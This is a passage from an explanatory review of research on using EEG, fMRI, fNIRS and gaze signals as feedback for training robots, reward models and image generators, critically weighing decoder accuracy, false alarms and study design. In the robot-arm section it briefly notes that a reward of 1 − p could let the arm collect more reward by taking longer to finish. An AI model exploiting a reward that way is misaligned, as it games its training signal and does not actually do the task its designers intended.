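P(liked | active) = P(active | liked) × P(liked) / [P(active | liked) × P(liked) + P(active | not liked) × P(not liked)]

Suppose the region is active for 60% of the answers a reader likes and 30% of those they don't. If they like half of all answers, the probability that they like an answer when the region is active is 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 67%. This probability depends heavily on the share of answers the reader likes.

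| Share of answers the reader likes | Probability of liking if the region is active | Probability of liking if the region is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 67% | 36% |
| 80% | 89% | 70% |

In the bottom row, "liked" is the better guess whether the region is active or quiet, and in the top row "not liked" always is, so the scan never changes the label in either row. The scan could still be used to weight labels by confidence, since 89% and 70% are different, but it can't pick out the rare bad answer from a good chatbot. Comparing two answers avoids this problem, because each is equally likely to be the favourite before the scan.

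Bartra and colleagues' percentages for the vmPFC, 56% and 15.6%, compare studies that found rising activity with studies that found falling activity. They don't show how often the region is active when one person reads an answer they like or dislike, so they aren't suitable for the formula, which would give 78% with even odds beforehand. Poldrack made a more suitable calculation for Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. Using a database of published experiments, he found that activity there raised the probability that people were doing a language task from 50% to only 69%.

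A trained decoder partly avoids the objection. Knutson and colleagues tested their decoder on known decisions and measured its errors, so they didn't have to assume how often the accumbens is active for unwanted products. Its 60% accuracy already accounts for purchases it wrongly inferred from irrelevant activity. But the error rates could be different for people reading chatbot answers than for people shopping. A developer who used the same decoder on chatbot answers would be relying on reverse inference until they had tested it on answers with known labels.

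### Repeated scans and rival analyses

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments with about 1,000 participants in total and found an average reliability of about 0.40. It also analysed two newer datasets in which people repeated the same tasks in the scanner. Reliability ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 in the brain regions the tasks were meant to activate.

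Like the pupil figures, these figures compare people with one another. Webb and colleagues' estimate of measurement error is more relevant to labels because it concerns differences between items for the same person, but it is hardly more encouraging.

Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied to Elliott in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable, but It Depends on What You Measure*. They argued that averaging activity in a single region makes poor use of the data, and that decoders that use the pattern of activity across many places can be much more reliable. Some choice studies support them. Webb and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Tusche and colleagues in which a pattern decoder predicted choices at least 75% of the time. However, Genevsky and colleagues predicted individual choices only slightly better from the whole brain (58.7%) than from selected regions (57.8%).

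More data per person also improves reliability. Han and colleagues (2022) tested a pattern of brain activity that tracks physical pain, and found a reliability of 0.84 within a day when they averaged about 70 trials per person. In a separate sample with 5 trials per person and a month between scans, reliability was 0.46. The longer gap may account for some of the drop. In classical test theory, raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.8 takes six times as much data if the errors are independent.

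Collecting more data is difficult for labelling, because the extra data have to concern the same output. Someone can receive the same painful heat 70 times, and Levy's participants could look at the same CD 11 times. But a person reading a chatbot's answer for the sixth time already knows its jokes and has found its mistakes, so the scan no longer records a first reaction.

Recent work on longer scans mostly aims to predict people's traits, such as their cognitive abilities. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) found that scans of about 30 minutes were on average the most cost-effective for this purpose. The extra minutes help because a trait stays the same throughout the scan, unlike a reader's opinion, which changes with every answer.

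Researchers can also reach different conclusions by analysing the same scans differently. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people who were accepting or rejecting gambles. Each team reported whether the data supported nine hypotheses, most of them about the vmPFC and the ventral striatum. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and on average 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis. Four of the hypotheses were that activity in one of these two regions would rise with the size of the possible gain, as Bartra and colleagues' results would suggest. For each of these four, only 21% to 37% of teams reported a significant effect.

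The teams' maps of brain activity were often more alike than their conclusions, because a small difference in the signal can determine whether a result counts as statistically significant. A decoder's developer can avoid that threshold by choosing one method of analysis in advance and measuring how often the decoder correctly predicts choices that were left out of its training data. But if the developer tries 70 methods and reports the best score, that score will be partly luck, and new recordings will be needed to find out how much.

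## Can brain signals tell a learning agent that it has made a mistake?

fMRI is too slow to follow a person's reactions from one moment to the next, but EEG can record them within milliseconds. When someone notices a mistake, the voltage at their scalp changes in a recognisable way for about half a second. Researchers have used this change, the error-related potential, to train agents (programs that try actions and learn from rewards) to steer simulated robots, play simple games and respond to hand gestures. The feedback usually helped. But each action was short, happened at a known time and was clearly right or wrong, which is seldom true of a chatbot's answer.

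### What happens when a person notices an error

In the early 1990s, researchers asked people to press keys as fast as they could and averaged the EEG that followed wrong presses. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review of the field, the voltage dips 50 to 200 milliseconds after the press. A rise usually follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds and seems to depend on the person being aware of the error. The dip is largest over the front and centre of the scalp and probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

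People show a similar response to mistakes they didn't make. In 2004 van Schie and colleagues found that people watching someone else do the task showed a dip about 252 milliseconds after that person made an error. Later experiments found responses to machines' mistakes, even when people could only watch the machine and not control it.

| Situation | Typical peaks, in milliseconds after the event |
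|---|---|
| A person presses the wrong key | Dip at 50 to 200, often followed by a rise at 200 to 500 |
| A cursor disobeys a person's command | Rise at 200, dip at 250, rise at 320, broad dip at 450 |
| A person watches a cursor move the wrong way | Rise at 200, dip at 260, rise at 330 |
| A person watches a robot make a mistake | Rise at 300, dip at 400 |

The review found no fixed set of peaks for each kind of error, and timings differed even between similar tasks. A decoder therefore has to learn the pattern from examples.

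To get the peaks in the table, researchers average the EEG over many recordings after errors, do the same after correct actions, and subtract one average from the other. A single response is a few microvolts high, smaller than the brain's ongoing activity, so it is much harder to detect than an averaged one.

Like a widening pupil, the response may partly reflect surprise. Errors are usually rarer than correct actions in these experiments, and the review notes that the rise after an error resembles the brain's response about 300 milliseconds after a rare event.

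### Turning the voltage into a reward

*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a fairly typical procedure. People watched a simulated robot move forward or turn once every 1.5 seconds while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. The computer marked the time of each action in the recording. The researchers then filtered out frequencies below 1 hertz, which are mostly slow drift, and above 40 hertz, where much of the noise from muscles and mains electricity lies. They reduced the recording from 2,048 to 128 readings a second and extracted the 0.8 seconds after each action.

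This leaves about 6,500 numbers per action (102 readings from each of 64 electrodes). The researchers had only about 600 actions per person to train the decoder, so they used a small neural network to limit overfitting. Another common approach is to combine the electrodes' signals first. A team in Bremen reduced the signals from 64 electrodes to 8 weighted combinations, chosen to make the error response stand out, and kept 35 readings from each, for a total of 280 numbers.

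The decoder puts out a probability p that the person saw an error. The simplest way to use it is to penalise the agent whenever p is above some threshold. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, keep the probability instead:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α sets how much the brain signal counts. If α is 0.3 and the decoder is 80% sure of an error, the agent loses 0.09. If the decoder is undecided, at 50%, the brain signal adds nothing.

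Akinola and colleagues trained the decoder using a path-finding program to label which actions were wrong. The decoder's accuracy therefore measures how well it detects departures from the shortest path. If a viewer preferred a longer route that stayed further from the furniture, and the decoder correctly detected their approval, that result would count as an error.

### What agents have learned

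Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez (2010) reported one of the first robot experiments in *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*. They recorded EEG from people watching a robot and could use single recordings to distinguish different levels of error. A learning algorithm was able to use the decoded rewards to learn new tasks similar to the original one.

In 2017 the Bremen team had seven people teach a simulated robot arm what their hand gestures meant. The arm could move left, right or forward. The algorithm received a reward of 0 if the decoder detected an error response after the movement, and 1 if it didn't. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91%, and the arm made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first. In a test with a real arm and seven people, two of whom had also done the simulation, balanced accuracy averaged 90% but ranged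 from 73% to 98%. The algorithm already had some training before it relied on the decoder, because the researchers had given it three examples of each gesture with perfect feedback. The fall in errors shows that the decoder's feedback was usable, but doesn't show how much time it saved.

Akinola and colleagues tested a harder task with much less accurate decoders. Their simulated robot had to cross an 11 by 12 metre room without hitting anything, which took at least 17 actions. It gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for a collision and 1 for any other step. It struggled to learn from these rewards alone because it almost never reached the goal by chance.

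Each of the seven participants watched the robot for 25 minutes, which produced about 1,000 decoded labels. A second small network used the labels to estimate the best action in each situation. The robot then trained without the person. It used the network's estimates in 80% of its early attempts, then less and less often, and not at all by halfway through training. This worked for the five people whose decoders were 60% to 67% accurate, but not for the two whose decoders were 56% and 57% accurate.

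A robot can still learn from a decoder that misjudges a third or more of the robot's actions, because similar situations recur and the errors can average out. If the decoder is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 labels for the same action in the same place is right about 85% of the time. Situations recurred often in this experiment because the goal never moved and the starting point varied by only 20 centimetres. A chatbot rarely gives the same answer to the same question 25 times, so there are fewer chances to average out the errors.

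In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), five people watched an agent play simple games on a grid, such as a maze. In the basic version, the agent asked for a label decoded from the person's brain signals at every step of its training, about 2,070 on average. In the improved version, people watched 20 example games beforehand, and the researchers used the labels to build a reward function that replaced the person during training. This took about 506 labels. At one action every 1.5 seconds, that reduced the watching time from 52 minutes to 13. The agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals.

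The researchers also compared the decoder with explicit feedback. Online workers watched an agent in a maze and pressed one key for a right move and another for a wrong one. With 1.5 seconds per move, they correctly labelled 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones, even after the researchers excluded those who responded to fewer than half the moves. The EEG decoder, in recordings from 12 people, correctly labelled 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. The comparison isn't fair, because anonymous online workers may pay less attention than volunteers in a laboratory, and most of them said they needed between 1.5 and 3 seconds, or longer, to label every move. A better test would collect key presses from the people wearing the electrodes and let them press only when they saw a mistake.

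### Most alarms can be false

Once an agent is fairly good, even an accurate decoder raises many false alarms, because most of the agent's actions are correct. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20% are wrong, and the decoder classifies 85% of both the wrong and the correct actions accurately. It flags 170 of the 200 wrong actions and 120 of the 800 correct ones, so only 59% of the 290 flagged actions are errors.

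| Share of actions that are wrong | Actions flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged actions that are really errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 85% |
| 20% | 290 | 59% |
| 5% | 185 | 23% |
| 1% | 157 | 5% |

The decoder is equally good in every row. If 20% of moves were wrong, only 38% of flagged moves would be real errors at the accuracies Xu and colleagues measured in the maze.

The absence of a flag is more informative. In the 20% row, 680 of the 710 unflagged actions (96%) are right. But 80% of all actions were right to begin with, so the gain is only about 16 percentage points.

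False alarms do the most damage late in training, when the agent seldom makes mistakes, which is one reason to reduce the weight of the brain signal over time. Akinola and colleagues phased out the decoded advice, and Xu and colleagues cut the weight of the decoded reward by 63% every 80 games. A developer can also raise the decoder's threshold. If 200 of 1,000 actions were errors, and a stricter decoder caught 60% of them but flagged 5% of right actions, 75% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 80 errors instead of 30.

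### A robot arm trained on replayed recordings

Recent work has moved from grid games to a simulated robot arm with several joints. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, the arm had to pick up a can and place it at a goal without touching a cereal box, a bottle and other items. The framework adds a continuous reward of 1 − p to the reward for finishing the task.

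In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal. It succeeded in none when the researchers rewarded it only for success and penalized it for collisions, and in 54% when they also rewarded it for staying close to an ideal path. The paper describes the brain signal as comparable to this hand-designed reward. That somewhat overstates the result, given the gap of 15 percentage points, although individual runs varied widely.

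Kim and colleagues varied the weight of the signal in a follow-up with a similar task.

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight helped, but at 0.5 the arm did worse than with no brain signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noisy signal made the arm too cautious, which would explain why it also had the fewest collisions at that weight. They conclude that small and moderate weights reduce collisions, but in their table only 0.3 of those weights did so. In the earlier experiment the highest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best, so a developer can't just copy the weight from one task to another.

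The formula 1 − p also gives the arm a positive reward even for actions that are probably wrong, so if an attempt ends when the arm succeeds, the arm could get more total reward by taking longer. The formula 0.5 − p largely avoids this problem.

The larger problem is that nobody watched either arm. Both experiments replayed EEG from an older public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. Kim and colleagues describe feeding the recordings to the decoder one after another during training. The reward would contain information about the arm's movements only if recordings of reactions to errors were played when the arm made errors. If a program matched them this way, the program already had information about which movements were wrong, and the EEG only added noise. These experiments can test how much noise a learning algorithm tolerates, but not whether a person's reactions would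 teach this arm to move as the person likes.

### Feedback from blood flow

fNIRS needs only a headband and tolerates more movement than EEG. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people with it and analysed 23. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a bird flying between pipes. The decoder had to tell good performance from poor. When it had trained on other data from the same people, it achieved an average F1 score (a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms) of 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

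The decoder failed on people whose data was not used in training, scoring between 44% and 54% depending on the task. Retraining with a fifth of the new person's data raised the average from about 49% to 55%. Decoders trained on a single person scored 79% on that person, but none of them worked on anyone else.

Even the scores on people the decoder was trained on may be too high. The decoder used windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started 1 or 2 seconds apart, so two 6-second windows could share 5 seconds of data. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the decoder can score well by recognising data it has already seen. Testing on a new person rules this out. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report apparently on the same participants, gave higher scores of up to 86% but found the same trouble with new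 people and new tasks.

A year later, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube. Adding the decoded brain signal to the reward made almost no difference, and using it to choose which past experiences the algorithm replayed more often helped a little. The largest gain came from using it to adjust the robot's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. This gain shrank when the researchers added artificial errors to the decoder's output, which suggests that the robot was using the decoded information.

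But the information may not have been the participants' opinion, because the researchers labelled each action by comparing it with what a nearly optimal robot would do. They acknowledge that people may have judged the actions differently. They also trained the decoders on data from all the available participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for a new user.

### New people, days and tasks

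EEG decoders seem to transfer between people better than fNIRS decoders. In the robot arm experiments, each decoder was trained on 11 people and tested on the twelfth. Accuracy was typically 70% to 90%, though for some people it was barely above chance. These accuracies aren't adjusted for how often errors occurred, so they would be less impressive if errors were uncommon in the recordings.

A decoder can also work across tasks if the tasks are similar enough. Xu and colleagues trained one on a game of catching a falling egg and tested it on the maze, with the same people. Its ranking score (AUC) was 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a decoder trained on the maze. A decoder trained on a third game, in which a cursor moved left or right to a target, scored only 0.69 on the maze. All three games had one action every 1.5 seconds, which probably helped the decoders work across games.

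The error response also varies with the kind of mistake. In the maze, the decoder detected 77% of wrong moves to a new square and 72% of cases where the agent wrongly stayed put. A chatbot's mistakes vary much more, and many are omissions, such as failing to mention that two medicines interact.

Recordings change between sessions too. The electrodes never sit in exactly the same place twice, the gel under them dries, and people get tired. Akinola and colleagues avoided most of this by training and using each decoder in one sitting, so the accuracies they report may not hold a week later. In Bremen, one person moved so much during a break that the cap slid backwards, and the researchers had to exclude that person.

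Movement can interfere with the recording even if the cap stays in place. Blinking or clenching the jaw produces a voltage many times larger than an error response. A decoder may also detect eye movements instead of the brain's response to the error, for example if people glance at the obstacle whenever the robot hits it. That decoder would work in the experiment but fail on a screen with a different layout.

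Finally, the person has to keep paying attention. Some of Santaniello's participants called watching the games "boring", and Akinola and colleagues suspect that boredom may explain one or both of their failed decoders. Watching a robot turn left and right for 25 minutes takes effort, even though nobody has to press a button.

### Does a written answer have a moment to lock on to?

All these decoders need a rough time for the error, though a small uncertainty is manageable. The Bremen team couldn't tell exactly when people recognised a wrong movement, so they tested two overlapping windows after the arm started moving and rewarded it only if they detected no error in either. Timing is harder with fNIRS because the blood response lags by 5 to 7 seconds. If the agent acts every 1.5 seconds, it takes three or four more actions before the response to the first one arrives.

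A 400-word answer takes about 100 seconds to read at four words a second, and the error could be anywhere in it. Suppose the decoder tests a new window every half second, or 200 windows in all, and the reader notices one mistake. If the decoder is right 85% of the time, it will probably catch the mistake, but it will also flag about 30 of the other 199 windows, so only about 3% of its flags will be right.

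Researchers could show the text one word at a time, which gives every word an exact starting time but makes reading slow and unnatural. They could instead use an eye tracker to mark when the reader's gaze reaches each word. But readers typically move to a new word every quarter of a second, and the brain's response to an error lasts about twice as long, so the responses to neighboring words overlap.

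Knowing when someone read a word doesn't show when they judged it. A reader may accept a false date and realise it was wrong only two sentences later, or never. Brain responses to language also reflect more specific things than whether an answer is good. Xu and colleagues mention a response that follows ungrammatical sentences, but chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes. If two answers are correct but one is clearer, the brain may have no error to respond to.

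Error-related potentials would work better with AI systems that act in separate steps. If an assistant opens the wrong file or clicks the wrong button while its user is watching, the computer can record exactly when that happened. The user pressing "stop" would be a far more reliable label, so the brain signal would mainly be useful for people who can't easily press anything, or for mistakes that users notice but don't bother to report. A generated image that appears all at once also has a clear starting time, but people may take several seconds to notice an error such as an extra finger.

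## Can brain signals show whether a person is satisfied with a generated image or a search result?

EEG recordings contain some information about whether a person is satisfied with what is on the screen. In a 2026 experiment, a decoder's predictions matched people's ratings of AI-generated images 81% of the time. Researchers have also used such decoders to re-rank search results and steer image generators. The results improved, but much of the improvement may have come from other parts of these systems. The method makes the most sense for people who can't speak or press a button.

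### Search results

Someone who searches for "permanent teeth" may want a dentist or want to know when children get their adult teeth. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Topography Adaptive Network for Satisfaction Modeling in Interactive Information Access System*, tested whether EEG could help a search engine determine which the person wants. They used recordings from 18 people who each did about 70 search tasks, looked at three or four results per task and said whether each result satisfied them.

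The researchers trained and tested the decoder on each person separately, using different search tasks for training and testing. Its ranking score (AUC) was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Three simpler decoders scored 0.52 on the same recordings, so the result depends heavily on the decoder's design.

They then used the decoded satisfaction to re-rank results the person hadn't seen yet. Their program takes five words from the results the person has already seen, favouring results the person seemed to like, and adds those words to the query. In the teeth example, the person was dissatisfied with a dentist's advice page and satisfied with a page about the age at which children get permanent teeth, so the program added words such as "child", "old" and "when".

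Extra words can help even without brain signals, so Ye and colleagues also tested a version that treated all seen results equally. The table's NDCG scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when useful results are nearer the top.

| Method | Top result | First five results | First ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.688 | 0.740 | 0.816 |
| Extra words, without EEG | 0.724 | 0.762 | 0.831 |
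| Extra words, weighted by EEG | 0.735 | 0.777 | 0.834 |

The brain signals account for between 16% and 40% of the total gain, depending on the column. The share is small partly because the program gives them little weight. It weights each result by 2 plus its decoded satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 1. If two results have satisfaction scores of 0.9 and 0.1, their weights are 2.9 and 2.1, a split of 58% to 42%. This limits both the harm from decoding errors and the benefit from correct decoding. Weighting the results by the participants' own answers would have shown how much information the decoder lost.

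A second test, on video recommendations, is less convincing. It used EEG recordings of 40 people who watched 16 short videos and rated how much they liked each one. The researchers cut each recording into one-second pieces, labelled each piece with its video's rating and divided the pieces at random between training and testing. Slow drift makes neighbouring seconds of EEG look alike, so the decoder could do well by matching test pieces to training pieces from the same recording. The overlapping windows in the fNIRS experiments created the same problem. Ye and colleagues report that decoded ratings were about as useful to a recommender as 30% to 40% of the true ratings, but this estimate is probably too high.

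### Faces that match a description

Slow drift has also caused problems in image generation. *Training on the test set?* (2018) criticised several systems that were said to turn a viewer's EEG into a picture of what they saw or thought. If an experimenter shows all the pictures of one kind together, a decoder can use the drift to learn when each recording was made instead of what the person was looking at.

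*Brain-Supervised Image Editing* (Davis, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2022) avoided this by mixing the pictures at random. Thirty people watched AI-generated faces, one every half second, and looked for a feature such as blond hair or a smile. They made a mental note of each match but didn't press anything. A match typically produces a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after the face appears, and the decoder learned to detect it.

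The generator makes each face from a list of 512 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicted the decoder's output from these numbers. The model's weights defined a direction in which faces became, for example, blonder, so the researchers could edit a new face by moving its numbers in that direction. An evaluator who didn't know how the researchers had made each edit rated how well the faces showed the intended feature.

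| Source of the direction | Average change in the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Manual labels | 0.65 |
| Decoded brain responses | 0.48 |
| The same brain labels, shuffled between faces | 0.04 |
| A random direction | 0.12 |

Shuffling breaks only the link between each face and the response to it, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.04 is good evidence that the brain responses guided the edits.

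However, the responses didn't measure preference. Dark-haired faces produced a larger response when people were looking for dark hair than when they were looking for blond hair. The signal shows that a face matches what the person was told to look for, whether or not they like it. It also doesn't show that a face is realistic. In *Synthetic-Neuroscore* (2019), 12 people looked for real faces in a rapid stream of images. Fakes from one generator still produced the response, although people almost always recognised them as fake when asked.

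Ma, Davis and colleagues (2026) have since published what appear to be the same recordings in *EEGFaceSem*, and they checked how much the rapid timing affects the decoder. The decoder's window runs until 0.9 seconds after a face appears, when the next face has already been on the screen for 0.4 seconds. With the full window, a simple decoder had a ranking score of 0.72. The score fell to 0.60 when they ended the window before the next face appeared, tested the decoder on separate blocks of trials, and used only faces shown between two non-matches. Some of this drop comes from losing real information, because the response to a match lasts until about 0.6 seconds and the shorter window ends at 0.48.

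Ma and colleagues also combined the responses of all 30 people to each face, which raised the best decoder's score from 0.77 to 0.95. A generator trained on these group labels produced the intended feature in 75% of pairs of images, compared with 83% for manual labels and 52% for random ones. Combining responses works for a feature like blond hair because everyone agrees on what it is, but people's tastes differ.

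### Attractive faces

In two earlier studies, the Helsinki researchers steered the generator for one person at a time. Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020), in *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, used EEG as feedback to adjust a face generator towards what the participant was looking for. Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images*, applied the idea to personal taste. Thirty people looked at generated faces and paid attention to the ones they found attractive, and the researchers used their brain responses to generate new faces for each person.

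The participants later judged the new faces alongside matched control faces, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which were which. The new faces matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, according to the university's announcement, republished by Technology Networks. This task is closer to labeling preference than identifying blond hair is, because only the participant knows the right answer. But the participants were still searching as instructed, so the result doesn't show that EEG would reveal the taste of someone just browsing.

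In the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, the researchers counted a face as a success when the participant said it was attractive. The experiment therefore can't support the paper's suggestion that the method might eventually expose stereotypes or unconscious bias.

### The Brain-LLM interface

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether they were satisfied with an image. Ten healthy people, with an average age of 21.5, each judged 130 images while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. The image prompts covered 14 kinds of difficulty, from counting objects to aesthetics. In each trial, the person read the prompt for five seconds, saw it with the image for three seconds and then pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They rated the image again immediately,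 and the researchers dropped the trial if the two ratings differed. The dataset is called BLID.

The decoders used EEG recorded from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. The best one, a large network pretrained on other people's EEG, was right 80.68% of the time on equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied trials. A much simpler decoder was almost as good, at 77.85%.

The researchers then connected the decoder to an image generator. If the decoder puts the chance that the user is satisfied at 50% or more, the system keeps the image. If not, a vision-language model (a model that interprets images and text) compares the image with the original request and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new image. The system can do this up to five times. The EEG only determines whether the system tries again, not how the prompt changes.

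Five people judged the images. They were satisfied with 64.76% of the first images from GPT-4o and 92.38% of the final ones. The success rate rose for all seven generators, and for Stable Diffusion XL it went from 3.33% to 27.62%. An appendix gives a success rate of 70% to 75% for the strongest generators, which doesn't match the figures for either the first or the final images.

### How far to trust the 81%

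Dropping the inconsistent trials probably raised the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone who wavers won't produce a clear brain response, but a working system would have to handle those users too. They don't report how many trials they dropped. If a fifth of all images leave people undecided, and the decoder can only guess on those, its overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 80.68% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 75%. Developers would most like help with the undecided cases, because clear failures are easier for a person or another model to detect.

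The researchers also don't explain how they divided the trials between training and testing. If they kept each person's data separate, the 81% applies to a user who has just spent an hour calibrating the system. If they mixed people, the decoder may have trained on nine people's responses to an image and then been tested on the tenth person's response to the same image. Most people will reject an image with the wrong number of coins, so the decoder could do well by recognising the image. The safest test would use both new people and new images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is still limited for people without their own calibration.

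The evidence is mostly against another concern, that the decoder was detecting the hand getting ready to press one button or the other. Accuracy was highest between 2 and 1 seconds before the press and fell in the last second, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas changed accuracy the least.

The timing of the button press could still reveal the answer. If someone presses half a second after the three-second image display ends, the EEG window covers 1.2 to 3.2 seconds after the image appeared. If they take two seconds, it covers 2.7 to 4.7 seconds. The change from image to rating screen therefore falls at a different point in the window depending on how long they took. If people answer faster when they're satisfied, the decoder could partly be detecting response time. Starting the window when the image appears would avoid this and let the system work without a button.

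### Would the images have improved anyway?

Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones. They didn't test a system that rewrote the prompt at random, rewrote it every time or let a model decide when to rewrite it. Without such a control, we can't tell how much the brain signal contributed to the rise from 65% to 92%.

A calculation of the success rate after up to five rewrites shows why. It assumes that people like 64.76% of first images, that the decoder is right 80.68% of the time whether or not they like the image, and that each new image succeeds or fails independently. The table gives the results both if rewriting the prompt improves the images and if it doesn't.

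| What triggers a rewrite | If people like 65% of rewritten images | If people like 90% of rewritten images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 65% |
| A coin toss | 65% | 77% |
| Always rewrite, five times | 65% | 90% |
| The EEG decoder | 88% | 92% |
| The user's own button press | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If rewriting doesn't improve the images, the gain comes entirely from the decoder, which tends to keep good images and reject bad ones. If rewriting raises the success rate to 90%, the system reaches 92%, almost exactly the published figure, but the brain signal adds only two percentage points over always rewriting. The exact numbers would differ for real prompts, which vary in difficulty, but the published results don't show which explanation is correct.

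Some evidence suggests that rewriting helped. People were satisfied with 3.33% of Stable Diffusion XL's first images. If rewriting made no difference, even a perfect judge choosing the best of six attempts would succeed at most 18% of the time, but the system reached 27.62%. This isn't conclusive, because the 3.33% probably represents only about seven images. However, an automatic measure of how well the images matched the prompt also rose, from 37.72 to 52.21.

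Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady improvement over five rounds shows that the system is guided by the EEG and isn't just restarting at random. But a vision-language model that fixes one fault per round would also produce steady improvement, even without EEG.

One good control would replay decisions the decoder made for other images. The system would rewrite prompts just as often, but the decisions would no longer depend on what the user thought of the image on the screen. This is the closed-loop equivalent of the shuffled labels that Davis and colleagues used. *Uni-Neur2Img* (2025) used a different kind of control, comparing a model that edits images from EEG and a written instruction against a version trained with the EEG set to zero. Researchers should also compare the decoder with a vision-language model that decides when to rewrite, because it needs no electrodes and is the alternative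 a developer would consider.

### People who cannot speak or move

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement, so someone with ALS may have a clear opinion of an image but no way to type or say it. Zhang and colleagues designed their system with such users in mind. In *Neural-Driven Image Editing*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2025) likewise propose letting people with limited movement or language edit images using brain and other bodily signals.

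A decoder that is right 81% of the time is less reliable than pressing a button, but it could let someone with no other way to answer choose an image rather than accept whatever the generator makes. Mistakes also matter less here, because a false "unsatisfied" usually just leads to another image. If the user looked at the same image three times and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time.

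A developer collecting training labels can hire people who are able to press buttons, so a decoder for mass labelling has to offer something their answers don't. Its mistakes also affect a model that many other people will use. It has to work for many people, while a patient's decoder only has to work for the patient, who may be willing to spend hours calibrating it.

A disabled user might also do better with a system that lets them choose an image deliberately. The generator could make six images and flash them one at a time while the user looks for the one they want, as participants did in the face experiments. Spelling devices for paralysed people already work this way, by detecting the brain's response to a chosen letter. The user would also know when they were giving feedback.

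Nobody with ALS took part in Zhang's experiment, so the 81% may not apply to people with the disease. Calibration is also harder for people who can't press a button, because the decoder needs examples with known answers. Many people with ALS can still move their eyes and could answer by looking at "yes" or "no" on the screen. A trial with these users should compare EEG with an eye tracker, which may be easier to wear and more accurate.

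## Does gaze improve the reward models used to train language models?

Reward models sometimes match human preferences more often when they receive reading times along with the text. But some of these results come from synthetic gaze, which a program predicts from the text and which therefore can't show what a particular reader thought. Gaze recordings from real readers might show this, but researchers have rarely used them to train a language model. In the most direct comparison so far, mouse movements were more useful than gaze.

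### How GazeReward works

GazeReward, a method from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, adds a small gaze predictor to an ordinary reward model. The predictor was trained on recordings of people reading, and it estimates how long a typical reader would look at each part of a new text. When the reward model scores an answer, the predictor receives the same question and answer and outputs one to five numbers per token, such as the total reading time and the length of the first fixation.

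The reward model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A small network converts the predicted reading times into vectors of the same length. The researchers either placed these gaze vectors in front of the text, between two special markers, or added each one to the vector of its token. During training, the gaze predictor stayed fixed, while the small network and the reward model learned from ordinary preference labels.

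The researchers built reward models from three open language models and trained them on two public collections of human judgements, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. They also tested the OASST1 models on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher, without synthetic gaze and with the best version of it.

| Reward model built from | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
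|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

The paper reports gains of over 10%, measured relative to the starting accuracy. The rise from 53.3% to 62.4% is a relative gain of 17%, or 9.1 percentage points.

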